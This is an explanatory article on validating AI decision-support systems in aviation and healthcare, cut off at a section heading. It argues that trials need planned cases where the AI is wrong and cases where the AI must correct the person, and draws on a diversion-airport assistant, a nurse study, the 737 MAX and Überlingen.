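# Testing AI support systems with cases where the AI is wrong and cases where the AI must correct the person

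## What is tested when a person and an AI system decide together

An AI support system advises, alerts or converses with a person who makes a decision or shares in making it. Such systems work in hospitals, control rooms and aviation. One program marks suspicious areas on an X-ray for a radiologist, and another suggests to a tower controller the order in which aircraft should use the runway. Both the person and the AI will sometimes be wrong, and designers pair them partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Testers can find out whether each does so only by watching how people and the system deal with mistakes on both sides.

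### Testing the model and validating the system

Developers usually test the model first, by running it on recorded cases with known answers and counting how often its output is correct. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for this in its 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which sets provisional objectives for companies that want approval for machine learning in aviation. One of the paper's worked examples is a system that finds the runway in camera images. Independent groups prepare the training and test data, and the developers have no access to the test data while they build the model.

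Validation tests more broadly whether people who use the system in realistic conditions achieve its purpose. (This differs from a machine-learning "validation set", which is data used for tuning a model.) In another of EASA's examples, a cockpit program listens to the controller's radio calls and suggests a frequency, which the pilot checks before tuning the radio. A model test can measure how many frequencies the program recognises, but not whether a pilot who has seen two hundred correct suggestions still checks the next one. EASA lists complacency and over-reliance as risks of this program. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and suggested that authorities ask whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones.

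Methods for testing a person and an AI together are less settled than methods for testing a model alone. Aircraft designers have to write down how they expect a crew to respond to each failure, and crews do not always respond that way. Manufacturers study crew responses in simulators under their own internal procedures, but *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) found no well-established industry document on how to validate these assumptions about people and machines. The paper defines a human–machine team as people and machine agents who work interdependently towards a collective goal. If the work is interdependent, tests should measure joint performance, the result that the person and AI achieve together, which can be better or worse than what either achieves alone.

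### The four case types

The example here is COMBI, a prototype cockpit assistant that proposes diversion airports. It comes from the European research project HAIKU, and the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL describes it in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025). COMBI helps a two-pilot crew when their destination and planned alternate have both become unusable, for instance because of a thunderstorm. Finding another airport can take a crew 12 to 15 minutes. They have to consider the remaining fuel, the runway, whether the airline has a maintenance or ground-handling contract there, and how the passengers will travel on. COMBI offers up to three airports in less than a minute, and the crew can question its selection before they choose.

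To judge whether the person or the AI is wrong, testers need a ground truth, meaning an answer to compare the decision with. They should set it before the trial, using fuller information than the crew or the AI will have. For a diversion, the ground truth is rarely a single airport, because two airports may both be safe, and preferring the one with better onward connections is a matter of airline policy. Testers can still define unacceptable choices, such as an airport whose runway is too short for the aircraft or one the aircraft cannot reach with its required fuel reserve intact. In a usable error case, the mistaken choice is clearly unacceptable.

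If testers know the correct answer to each case, they can sort the cases by whether the AI's output is right and whether the person's own judgement is right.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | **Both right.** They agree quickly, the AI raises no mistaken objection, and the person keeps to the right answer. | **AI-error case.** The person rejects or repairs the AI's output and reaches the right answer. |
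| Person wrong | **Human-error case.** The AI objects in time, and the person checks and changes course. | **Both-wrong case.** Something prompts a fresh check before the decision becomes irreversible. |

Suppose the crew can reach two airports, A and B. A is suitable. B is nearer, but its long runway closed this morning for repairs and its only other runway is too short for the aircraft.

Cases where the captain and the assistant both choose A show how the system can hinder the crew in ordinary use. The assistant may slow the crew down with needless questions. It may also make a false correction, which is an objection to a person who was right, and talk the captain out of A.

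In the AI-error case, the assistant proposes B because its airport data are a day old, but the first officer has read the notice of B's closure. A good outcome is that the crew rejects B and chooses A, perhaps from further down the assistant's list. A crew that rejects B but then loses faith in the assistant, switches it off and burns fuel for 15 minutes while searching by hand has caught the error but still done badly.

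In the human-error case, the assistant has the closure notice, and the captain, who landed at B last month and remembers a long runway, announces that they are going there. The assistant has to object while the crew can still turn, and the crew have to act on the objection, which is called uptake. The assistant may stay silent, it may object once and then give way when the captain insists, which is called capitulation, or it may keep objecting and the crew may dismiss it. All three failures end at the wrong airport, but each needs a different fix, so a developer who records only the final choice of airport can't tell which fix is needed.

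If neither the captain nor the assistant has received the closure notice, both choose B, and their agreement looks like confirmation even though both relied on the same outdated data. The error must then be caught by a third source, such as the controller, or by a habit of confirming the runway before committing to it. The situation is somewhat better if their errors differ. If the assistant proposes B and the captain wants airport C, which is beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the disagreement gives the crew a reason to check again.

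A model's accuracy only loosely constrains how well a person and the model decide together, as an invented example shows. Suppose that over 100 diversions the assistant is right 90 times and the crew, working alone, 80 times, with statistically independent errors. On average, both are right in 72 cases, only the crew in 8, only the assistant in 18, and neither in 2. A crew that always follows the assistant is right 90 times, and one that always keeps to its own judgement is right 80 times. With the same model, the total would be 98 if every disagreement were settled in favour of whichever party was right, and 72 if every disagreement went the other way. Real crews fall somewhere in this range, and a test in which the advice is always correct cannot show where. The assumption of independent errors is also generous, because the more the crew and the assistant rely on the same weather reports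 and notices, the more often both are wrong, and choosing well between their opinions does not help in those cases.

### Forms of support, and the EASA levels

How an error can be found depends on what the AI system does for the person. Support takes roughly four forms, and many products combine them. Advice is a proposed answer, like COMBI's short list of airports. An alert draws attention to a condition without proposing a whole decision. In critique, the person makes a plan first and the system looks for faults in it. For example, the captain would enter "divert to B" and the system would reply with the closure notice. In conversation, both sides ask, explain and answer over several turns.

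EASA instead classifies AI systems by how they contribute to the task and how much authority the user keeps. Authority here means the ability to decide without the other party's approval. The 2024 concept paper has six levels, and the last column below shows how they apply to the diversion.

| EASA level | What the AI does | User's authority | Diversion example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full | Shows weather and expected fuel on arrival for each airport |
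| 1B, human assistance | Helps the user choose between options | Full | Lists suitable airports; the crew choose and act |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically, and may decide, under the user's direction | Full | Flies the route to the airport that the crew chose |
| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions and actions itself, under supervision | Partial | Negotiates the choice and takes over tasks as the situation changes |
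| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; the user can override it when an alert calls for that | Limited | Diverts by itself while a remote operator stands by |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable | Diverts with nobody to override it |

EUROCONTROL places COMBI between 2A and 2B because the crew can to some degree negotiate with it. Level 3B is outside the subject because no person remains in the decision. EASA is still revising the scheme. Its conference paper of September 2026 starts the scale at a new Level 0, for automated gathering and analysis of information with no direct user interaction. EASA (2026) also opened a draft third issue of the concept paper, with material on Level 3, for comment until 12 August. According to a blog post on that draft, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the levels from 1A to 3B remain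 in place.

### Why initiative matters for correction

A person who is making a mistake usually does not know it, and so does not ask about it. The captain who remembers a long runway at B has no reason to ask about its length. He may well ask the assistant something else, such as the best arrival route into B, and a system that answers only what he asks will give him a good route without telling him that the runway is unusable. A system built to challenge assumptions can still help, but only if his question happens to reveal the false one.

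An AI system can correct a person without being asked if it has access to the person's plan or actions, information that contradicts them, and permission to interrupt early enough to be useful. FOCUS, a HAIKU prototype, does this for a single pilot startled by a sudden event. Sensors detect signs of startle in the pilot's breathing, heart rate and skin conductance, while an eye tracker follows the pilot's gaze. FOCUS compares where the pilot is looking with where the emergency procedure requires attention, and highlights the neglected display if the two differ. EUROCONTROL reports that in two simulations of a lightning strike, the system helped airline pilots quickly regain control and understand the situation.

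Testers planning human-error cases should find out what triggers a system's output before drawing conclusions from its EASA level, because the level does not settle whether the system can speak up unprompted. EUROCONTROL singles out 2B as the level at which the AI can take initiative and negotiate. EASA's definitions support this: at 2A the system helps the user towards the user's own goal, while at 2B the two share a goal, which gives the system grounds to object when the user strays from it. But a simple warning tone sounds unprompted even though it has no authority over any decision, and a fluent chatbot may offer nothing until somebody types.

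EASA's objectives for systems that use spoken natural language require the system to take some initiative. It should monitor the crew's replies and their use of the controls, notice a probable misunderstanding, and help to resolve it. It should normally wait its turn to speak, but it may interject when the crew are not dealing with an emergency. Most of these objectives concern errors in communication, such as a misheard instruction. The objectives on misunderstanding do not cover the harder case of a captain who understood everything and chose badly.

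An AI system's initiative is a disadvantage when the AI is wrong. HAIKU's tower assistant proposes a runway sequence and puts it into effect after a short period if the controller does nothing. If the sequence is wrong and the controller is distracted, it takes effect anyway, whereas it would not have if the assistant had to wait for approval.

### Trials, hidden operators and questionnaires

Validation normally takes place in a simulator, where licensed pilots or working clinicians respond to planned events. EUROCONTROL argues that today's simulations with human crews must also include AI, and that crews must practise recovering when it fails or becomes unavailable.

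Often the AI is not ready, or cannot be made to produce the required mistake at the right moment. Experimenters can then use a Wizard of Oz test, in which a hidden human plays the part of the AI. The pilots hear a synthetic voice in the cockpit, while an experimenter in the next room chooses its lines from a script. This gives close control over errors, because the wizard can recommend airport B in one flight, object to it in the next, and give way to the captain or persist as the design requires. The method shows how people respond to a certain behaviour, but not whether a real system would behave that way. A wizard who improvises, or who understands garbled speech in a noisy cockpit better than any software, will also make the system seem better than it is. Strict scripts and realistic delays limit this problem.

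Testers commonly measure workload and situation awareness as well as the decisions themselves. Workload is the demand of the task relative to the person's capacity, and both too much and too little cause problems. EUROCONTROL expects AI to make quiet periods followed by sudden peaks in workload more common, especially when the AI stops working. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Both matter in error cases because a crew that has lost track of the notices about the runway cannot catch a bad proposal, and a crew at the limit of its capacity may not take in a good correction.

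The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After the task, participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each on a scale that converts to 0–100. In the full version, they also go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, from 0 to 5, and the overall score is the weighted average of the six ratings. Many researchers skip the pairs and use the unweighted average.

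The usual questionnaire for situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor developed for aircrew. Its common form has ten items, each rated from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands of the situation (D), four the attention the person could supply (S), and three the person's understanding of the situation (U). The score is U − (D − S) and ranges from −14 to 46.

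Both instruments record how the task felt to the crew, which limits what they can show about errors. A crew that calmly accepts the closed runway at B may report low workload and excellent understanding, while a crew that caught the error may report more effort because checking takes effort. A lower NASA-TLX score is therefore an improvement only if the decisions were still sound. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is a more objective way to measure situation awareness. Experimenters freeze the simulation, blank the displays and ask questions with checkable answers. Asking "How long is the usable runway at B?" would distinguish the crew that caught the error from the one that missed it.

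## Why tests with correct advice alone mislead

Suppose a developer takes twenty crews through the diversion in a simulator. The assistant proposes a suitable airport every time, and each crew would have chosen a suitable one without it. The crews decide in two minutes instead of twelve and would like to keep the assistant. The developer has learned how the system performs when both the assistant and the crew are right. But nobody can tell from this trial whether a crew would reject an airport with a closed runway, or whether the assistant would talk a captain out of a bad plan. Neither situation came up, so an assistant that couldn't object to a plan would have earned the same score.

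Unplanned errors may occur in a trial, but a developer can't count on them. If one crew in twenty makes a serious mistake in a given scenario, a trial with twenty crews has a 36% chance of containing no such mistake (0.95 to the power of 20). One or two mistakes would still be too few to judge the assistant by, and they would be averaged with many more flights that went well.

### Nurses with accurate and misleading predictions

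In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, measured how differently people perform when an AI is right and when it is wrong. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patient cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they reported high concern for the emergency patients and low concern for the others.

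Every case came with a display of the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. The experimenters varied what the AI added to it:

- nothing
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations that marked the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a study with cases ranging from ones where the AI did well to ones where it was badly wrong. Participants performed 53% to 67% better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

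Performance can fall by more than 100% here because good performance means rating emergencies above non-emergencies, and people can get that order backwards. A count of correct answers could not fall that far, since it cannot go below zero. Neither of the two accounts gives the exact formula, but an invented example shows how such a figure can arise. If nurses without AI gave emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 3, the gap would be 4 points. A loss of 100% would shrink the gap to zero, and the ratings would no longer distinguish the two groups. A loss of 120% would turn it into −0.8, for instance with emergencies at 4.6 and the others at 5.4, so the nurses would be more worried about the patients who were in no danger. This reading fits the researchers' description, in which participants with misleading predictions consistently took emergencies for non-emergencies and vice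 versa.

Participants without AI handled some of these cases easily. The misleading prediction therefore led participants with AI to misjudge cases they would otherwise have judged correctly, which a test of the algorithm alone would not have revealed. Annotations shown alone had a similar but weaker effect. Adding them to the prediction made no significant difference, even where the marked data did not support the prediction. Rayo attributes this to the prediction, a solid red bar on the screen, overwhelming everything else. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. Morey and colleagues do not think the participants were lazy or knowingly let the machine decide.

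An average over all cases would hide most of this. Suppose the gain from a correct prediction is 60% and the loss from a misleading one is 108%, the midpoints of the two ranges. If 95 predictions in 100 are correct and 5 are misleading, the average is a gain of about 52%, which looks excellent even though the judgements in those five cases are worse than useless. The average would stay positive until more than a third of the predictions were misleading. Real predictions are often somewhere between very good and very bad, so the true figures would be less extreme, but an average can still hide harm in this way. The researchers therefore want results for strong, mediocre and poor AI performance reported separately, and call their method Joint Activity Testing.

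Morey and colleagues write about "human experts", but 450 of the 462 participants were students, and experienced nurses may be harder to mislead. The researchers respond that in studies of this kind neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who recovers from an AI's mistakes. The participants also rated patients on a screen and could not check on them at the bedside. Since the prediction was part of the display, the study measures how AI advice shapes a judgement, but not whether an AI can change the mind of a nurse who has already settled on the wrong one.

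### A cockpit trial without planned errors

*Human intelligent machine teaming in single pilot operation* (Minaskan, Alban-Dromoy and colleagues, 2022) describes a more conventional trial, designed to find out what sort of assistant would help an airline pilot who flies alone. The pilots flew a simulated Airbus A320 towards Bremen with fuel for about 50 minutes. A truck stuck on the runway forced them to break off the landing, the wind shifted, part of the electrical system failed, and they had to land on a different runway before the fuel ran out.

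In this Wizard of Oz test, an experimenter voiced the assistant, named Jack, and sent messages to the pilot's augmented-reality headset. The headset laid text over the pilot's view of the cockpit and highlighted the switches to press. Jack could not press any buttons. Of the 22 pilots who completed the trial, five flew without Jack, five had a version that spoke only when asked, seven had one that volunteered information, and five had one that also explained the information it volunteered. Ten other pilots flew the same scenario in normal two-pilot crews as the baseline.

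Afterwards the pilots filled in questionnaires on workload (NASA-TLX) and situation awareness (SART). The average workload score was 63 in the two-pilot crews, 73.1 with the assistant that waited for questions and 70.2 with the one that explained itself. The average situation awareness score was 22 with the explaining assistant and 15.1 in the two-pilot crews. Minaskan and colleagues acknowledge that none of the differences was statistically significant, but they still conclude that the proactive versions led to better situation awareness. Their data don't support that conclusion.

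With five to seven pilots in a group, only very large differences would have reached significance. A larger trial with the same design would still have left a more important gap, because all the planned faults were in the aircraft, the weather or the airport. The paper reports no planned error by the assistant, such as a wrong fuel figure, or by the pilot, and its results include no score for the pilots' decisions. Even a significant advantage on SART would have shown only that pilots felt better informed when a helper gave them good information.

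Planned pilot errors would also have made the comparison between the versions of Jack much more informative. If a pilot had unknowingly misread the fuel state, the version that waited for questions would probably have failed to correct the mistake, while the proactive versions would have had a chance to. That difference cannot appear in a flight where the pilot makes no such mistake. The study is still useful as an early test of an interface, which is how the researchers present it, and they planned to replace the hidden experimenter with a real AI later. The lack of planned errors becomes a problem only if somebody treats such results as evidence that the pilot and assistant are safe together.

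### The 737 MAX and Überlingen

Two aviation disasters show what happens when errors occur in service that no trial had adequately covered. The systems were rule-based automation, not AI in today's sense, and one acted on the aircraft directly instead of giving advice. But in both disasters, safety depended on how a crew responded when the machine and the people disagreed.

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with a function called MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. MCAS moved the horizontal surface at the tail to bring the nose down when either of two sensors indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On 29 October 2018, one of these sensors on a Lion Air flight read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each time until the last few, and the aircraft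 crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a similar failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed 157 people.

Boeing had tested a case in which MCAS acted wrongly, as the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, and pilots judged how serious the hazard was. Boeing assumed that a crew would readily recognise the unwanted movement and follow the known procedure for a runaway stabiliser. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the simulator pilots did not experience the fault's other effects. On the accident flights, the captain's control column shook, which warns of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The crews had to find the one urgent problem among these signals,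 and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

On the flight before the Lion Air accident, a third crew met the same fault in the same aircraft and survived. They worked through three checklists, switched off the electric stabiliser control and trimmed the aircraft by hand until they landed. If a trial had tested only that crew, the design would have seemed tolerable. The NTSB found that the crews responded differently on all three flights and that no response matched the assumptions. It recommended that safety assessments consider every alert and indication that could accompany a failure. An AI-error case can be too easy if it shows the error without its usual symptoms, and a crew that passes it may still fail in service.

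At Überlingen, in southern Germany, the machine's advice was right. On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at the same altitude on crossing courses. The controller in Zurich was alone at his post. He was handling a delayed arrival at a second workstation, the telephone lines were out of order, and he noticed the conflict late. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that coordinates with the equipment in the other aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The German accident investigators give the sequence in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

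| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend; the Tupolev is already starting down |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says to climb; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
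| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent by radio; the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster, and the copilot calls this out |

All 71 people died, although the correction had come in time, in a clear voice, and a crew member had repeated it aloud. The captain still had reasons to follow the controller, who had spoken first, sounded sure and repeated himself. The airline's operations manual also contradicted itself. It described air traffic control as having the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. The BFU judged that the controller's instruction came too late to keep the prescribed distance between the aircraft, but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not sent the other aircraft down as well.

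The investigators also assumed that the Tupolev crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. In a simulator session without a mistaken human instruction, this crew would therefore probably have climbed as required, and an observer would have concluded that crews act on the system's corrections. Testing whether crews still do so when a person they trust contradicts the system requires a separate case. The Tupolev crew had never practised such a situation, because their airline's simulators did not have TCAS.

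### What pooled experiments show

Accidents show that people and machines can combine badly, but not how often they do. To estimate how often, researchers pool experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare studies with different scales, the researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

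People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A developer who compares nurses with the tool against nurses without it can report a success even though the nurses often reach a wrong answer when the tool's output was correct. The losses against the better of the two were concentrated in tasks where people choose between fixed options, which is what most AI support systems are for, and in tasks where the AI alone was better than the person alone (g = −0.54). Where the person was better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46).

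A study by Cabrera and colleagues, which the review discusses, shows this contrast. Both tasks used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People recognising birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

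Even these totals don't show a designer how often people catch the AI's errors or reject its good advice. If people had simply copied the AI on the hotel reviews, they would have scored 73%. They scored 69%, so the share of answers they wrongly changed must have been four percentage points larger than the share they corrected. In every 100 answers, they may have corrected 2 wrong ones and rejected 6 right ones, or corrected 15 and rejected 19. In the first case people hardly ever catch the AI's errors, and in the second they catch many but also reject much good advice. These problems need different remedies, and a designer can distinguish them only by separating the results according to whether the AI was right.

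Later work qualifies the meta-analysis but does not overturn it. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, points out that the overall loss disappears in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is an automated meta-analysis of newer studies, many of them on generative AI, and almost none of them were in the earlier meta-analysis. It again finds that AI helps people but that the two together do worse than the better one alone, which suggests that better models have not solved the problem. AI agents select and code its studies, so its figures call for some caution.

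Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) raise a more fundamental challenge in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that the typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice, in which participants never learned whether they had been right. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback. Among studies that showed people the AI's explanations, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when there was no feedback (g = −0.31) and tended to do better when there was (g = 0.30, though the interval includes zero). None of the experiments varied feedback on purpose, so, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, the difference could have other causes.

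If they are right, some of the bleak results describe newcomers who had no chance to learn when the AI is unreliable. Developers would then have a reason to train participants before a validation trial, but they would still need to include cases where the AI is wrong. Feedback can teach a nurse to distrust a certain kind of prediction only if she sees some wrong predictions of that kind and finds out they were wrong. A training course in which the AI is always right would teach her to follow it.

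### Will errors become too rare to matter?

A developer may object that this problem is temporary, because models are improving quickly, and once wrong advice is rare enough, how people respond to it will hardly affect the outcome. The objection is reasonable if we consider only total harm. Suppose a hospital makes 100,000 decisions a year with an AI that is wrong in 10% of them, and the staff miss 40% of its errors. Then 4,000 errors get through. With a better model that is wrong in 0.1% of cases, the staff might become so trusting that they miss 80% of its errors, but only 80 would get through, so almost anyone would prefer the better model.

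Whether 80 errors are acceptable depends on what they do to patients, and the figure itself depends on staff missing 80% of errors, a rate that somebody has to measure. Boeing's analysis of MCAS shows the danger of assuming how people will respond. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a class for failures with a remote probability and moderate effects, such as a higher workload for the crew. The effects were moderate only if the pilots responded promptly. When real crews did not, the same failure was catastrophic, and a probability that is tolerable for a major failure is far too high for a catastrophic one.

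The error rate a developer measures may also be too low. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of AI at the bedside, cites evidence that such tools, including commercial programs for predicting sepsis, performed substantially worse in practice at several hospital sites. Using a good tool may also change people's own skills. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, a review of human factors in bowel examinations, warns against calling a system successful because it finds more lesions if it also weakens the doctor's unaided vigilance. A trial with only correct advice would record the additional lesions but not the weakened vigilance.

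Better models also change the person's role. In the pooled experiments, when the AI alone performed better than the person alone, adding the person tended to make the results worse, and a developer might conclude that the AI should decide by itself. Where law or safety rules keep a person in the decision, much of that person's remaining task is to catch the few errors the AI still makes. A validation trial without AI errors doesn't test how well the person does this.

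The objection also concerns only the AI's errors. In the earlier invented example of 100 diversions, only the crew was right in 8 cases and only the assistant in 18. If the assistant's accuracy rises to 99%, the first number falls below one and the second rises to almost 20. The crew should then give way in nearly every disagreement, and the gain from the better model depends on whether they do. At Überlingen, TCAS worked as designed in both aircraft, and greater accuracy would not have helped a crew who had already decided to follow the controller.

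## Cases in which the AI is wrong

Designers of an advisory system cannot foresee every situation it will meet, and its advice may be badly wrong in one they did not foresee. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, called this weakness brittleness. They pointed out that the usual safeguard is to keep a person in the loop, whose expertise has to make up for what the system lacks. They had 30 airline pilots plan routes with several designs of a planning tool and found that the design strongly influenced how the pilots reasoned and performed.

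An AI-error case tests whether the crew catches the AI's mistake. The 1997 result suggests that a good score holds only for the design tested. If the developer later changes how the tool presents its proposals, crews may no longer catch the same error.

### Classes of AI error

In the diversion example, where airport B has lost its only long runway, the assistant could fail in six ways:

- False advice: it proposes B.
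- Omission: it gives B's weather, distance and fuel correctly but leaves out the closure.
- Stale or missing input: it calculates correctly from yesterday's airport data.
- Right answer with the wrong reason: it recommends A because of fog at B.
- Wrong answer with a persuasive explanation: it proposes B and adds that B is nearer, has clear weather and has a maintenance contract with the airline. All of this is true, and none of it concerns the runway.
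- Silent failure: it has stopped working, but the last list is still on the screen and looks current.

The classes overlap because stale input can cause false advice. Separating them still helps testers, because each calls for a different check by the crew. A crew can catch false advice by comparing it with the airport notices, but to catch an omission they have to think of a question that nothing on the screen suggests. In the wrong-reason case, the crew end up at A, so a score based only on the airport would count the trial as a success. To expose the error, the experimenters can let the fog at B clear halfway through the flight and see whether the crew turn towards B's closed runway.

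Some silent failures are invisible to any single user. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. A check of 38,455 hospital stays showed that the model missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians could not have worked out these rates because they see alerts one patient at a time. A simulator case cannot test for such a failure either, so the hospital has to monitor the model's results across all patients.

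### Finding the errors with a hazard review

Testers who write down only the errors that come to mind will miss some. The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which chemical engineers devised for process plants, makes the search more systematic. A small group goes through a design one flow at a time and states what each flow is meant to do. It then applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "late", "part of" and "other than", to that purpose and asks what each resulting deviation would look like, what could cause it and what would follow.

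In a chemical plant the flows are liquids and gases. In an AI support system they are pieces of information. For the diversion assistant, a review might produce these entries:

| Flow and its intention | Guide word | Deviation | Class of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: current notices reach the assistant | Late | The notices are a day old | Stale or missing input |
| Proposal: airports that this aircraft can use | Other than | B is on the list because the assistant uses the landing distance of a smaller aircraft | False advice |
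| Restrictions: everything that limits the choice | Part of | The list shows B's weather but not its closed runway | Omission |
| Reason: the fact that decided the ranking | Other than | The assistant cites fog at B, not the closure | Right answer, wrong reason |
| Reason: the fact that decided the ranking | As well as | True but irrelevant advantages accompany the proposal of B | Wrong answer, persuasive explanation |
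| Status: the crew can see whether the list is current | No | The assistant has stopped and nothing indicates it | Silent failure |

Researchers in the HAIKU project applied HAZOP to their runway-sequence assistant for tower controllers. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) presents the results of a companion method, SHELL, which examines procedures, equipment, environment and people in turn. SHELL produced cases that a designer might not have thought of. If the link between the assistant and the controller's screen fails, the displayed sequence stays the same while the traffic changes. If aircraft from a flying school arrive unannounced, the assistant does not automatically include them in the sequence. The SHELL analysis also considered a controller who takes over from a colleague while the sequence is changing.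 Such a handover would make an AI error harder to notice, so testers can combine it with either of the other cases. Each analysis took one to five days plus preparation.

Guide words apply to one message at a time and can miss faults that appear only across several messages. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) suggest also asking, for every exchange between person and machine, whether the same input always gives the same output, whether a small change in the input changes the output a lot, and whether performance declines gradually at the edge of the conditions the system was designed for.

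Their invented example is a program that recommends where to fit an unplanned arrival into a landing sequence. The failures they identify include a recommendation that keeps changing and one that the controller cannot understand. They trace the second failure back to possible causes, such as unusual data, and forward to its effects. After several confusing recommendations, a controller might ignore the program altogether or accept its output without understanding it. A test that stops after the first confusing recommendation cannot show which of these opposite reactions will develop.

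### Choosing and writing a case

A review usually finds more failures than a trial can include. *AI Mismatches* (2025), which offers a method for finding potential harms before development begins, sorts errors by how easily users can detect them and how much effort it takes to correct them. Errors that are severe, hard to detect and hard to undo should go into the trial first. One or two obvious errors are also worth adding, because a crew that misses those is probably not checking at all.

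Severity and detectability need separate grades because people tend to confuse them. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that looks for people in railway images. They rated it lower when it missed people in danger, but also when it missed people who were easy to see. A subtle error may do far more harm than an obvious one. Specialists can grade severity in advance by what would happen if nobody caught the error. In the diversion, an airport without a maintenance contract costs the airline money, one that leaves little spare fuel reduces the safety margin, and one without a usable runway could lead to the loss of the aircraft.

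Measuring how easily people can detect an error is better than guessing. Before the main trial, testers can give the output to a few qualified people and count how many find the error. *EduPanel* (2026) did something similar with experts who checked AI agents' ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Testers need this false-alarm rate too, because someone who objected to every rating would catch every error without telling correct ratings from incorrect ones.

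The people in this pilot study should resemble the intended users, because an error that experienced people catch easily can be hard for inexperienced people to catch. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of cases as unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without the AI.

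Suppose the testers choose the failure in which day-old data put airport B on the list. They first set the ground truth that B is unacceptable and that A and one other airport are acceptable. Then they make sure the crew can find something that contradicts the assistant, such as a notice in the flight briefing. Without such evidence, they have written a both-wrong case.

Everything else on the display should look as it would in service. If the real display shows the date of the data in small print, the test display should show it in the same small print. Finally, two or three specialists who did not write the case try to solve it and to defend the wrong answer. If one of them can make a respectable argument for it, the testers need a clearer error.

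Testers learn much more from a case in which the assistant is wrong if they also write a matched version in which it is right. Half of the crews get the wrong list and half get the right one, so a difference between the two groups cannot come from one flight being harder than the other. A third version without the assistant shows how crews manage alone. Without that version, testers cannot tell whether crews with the wrong list did worse because the list misled them or because they lacked the help that the right list gave.

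### Errors from real use and seeded errors

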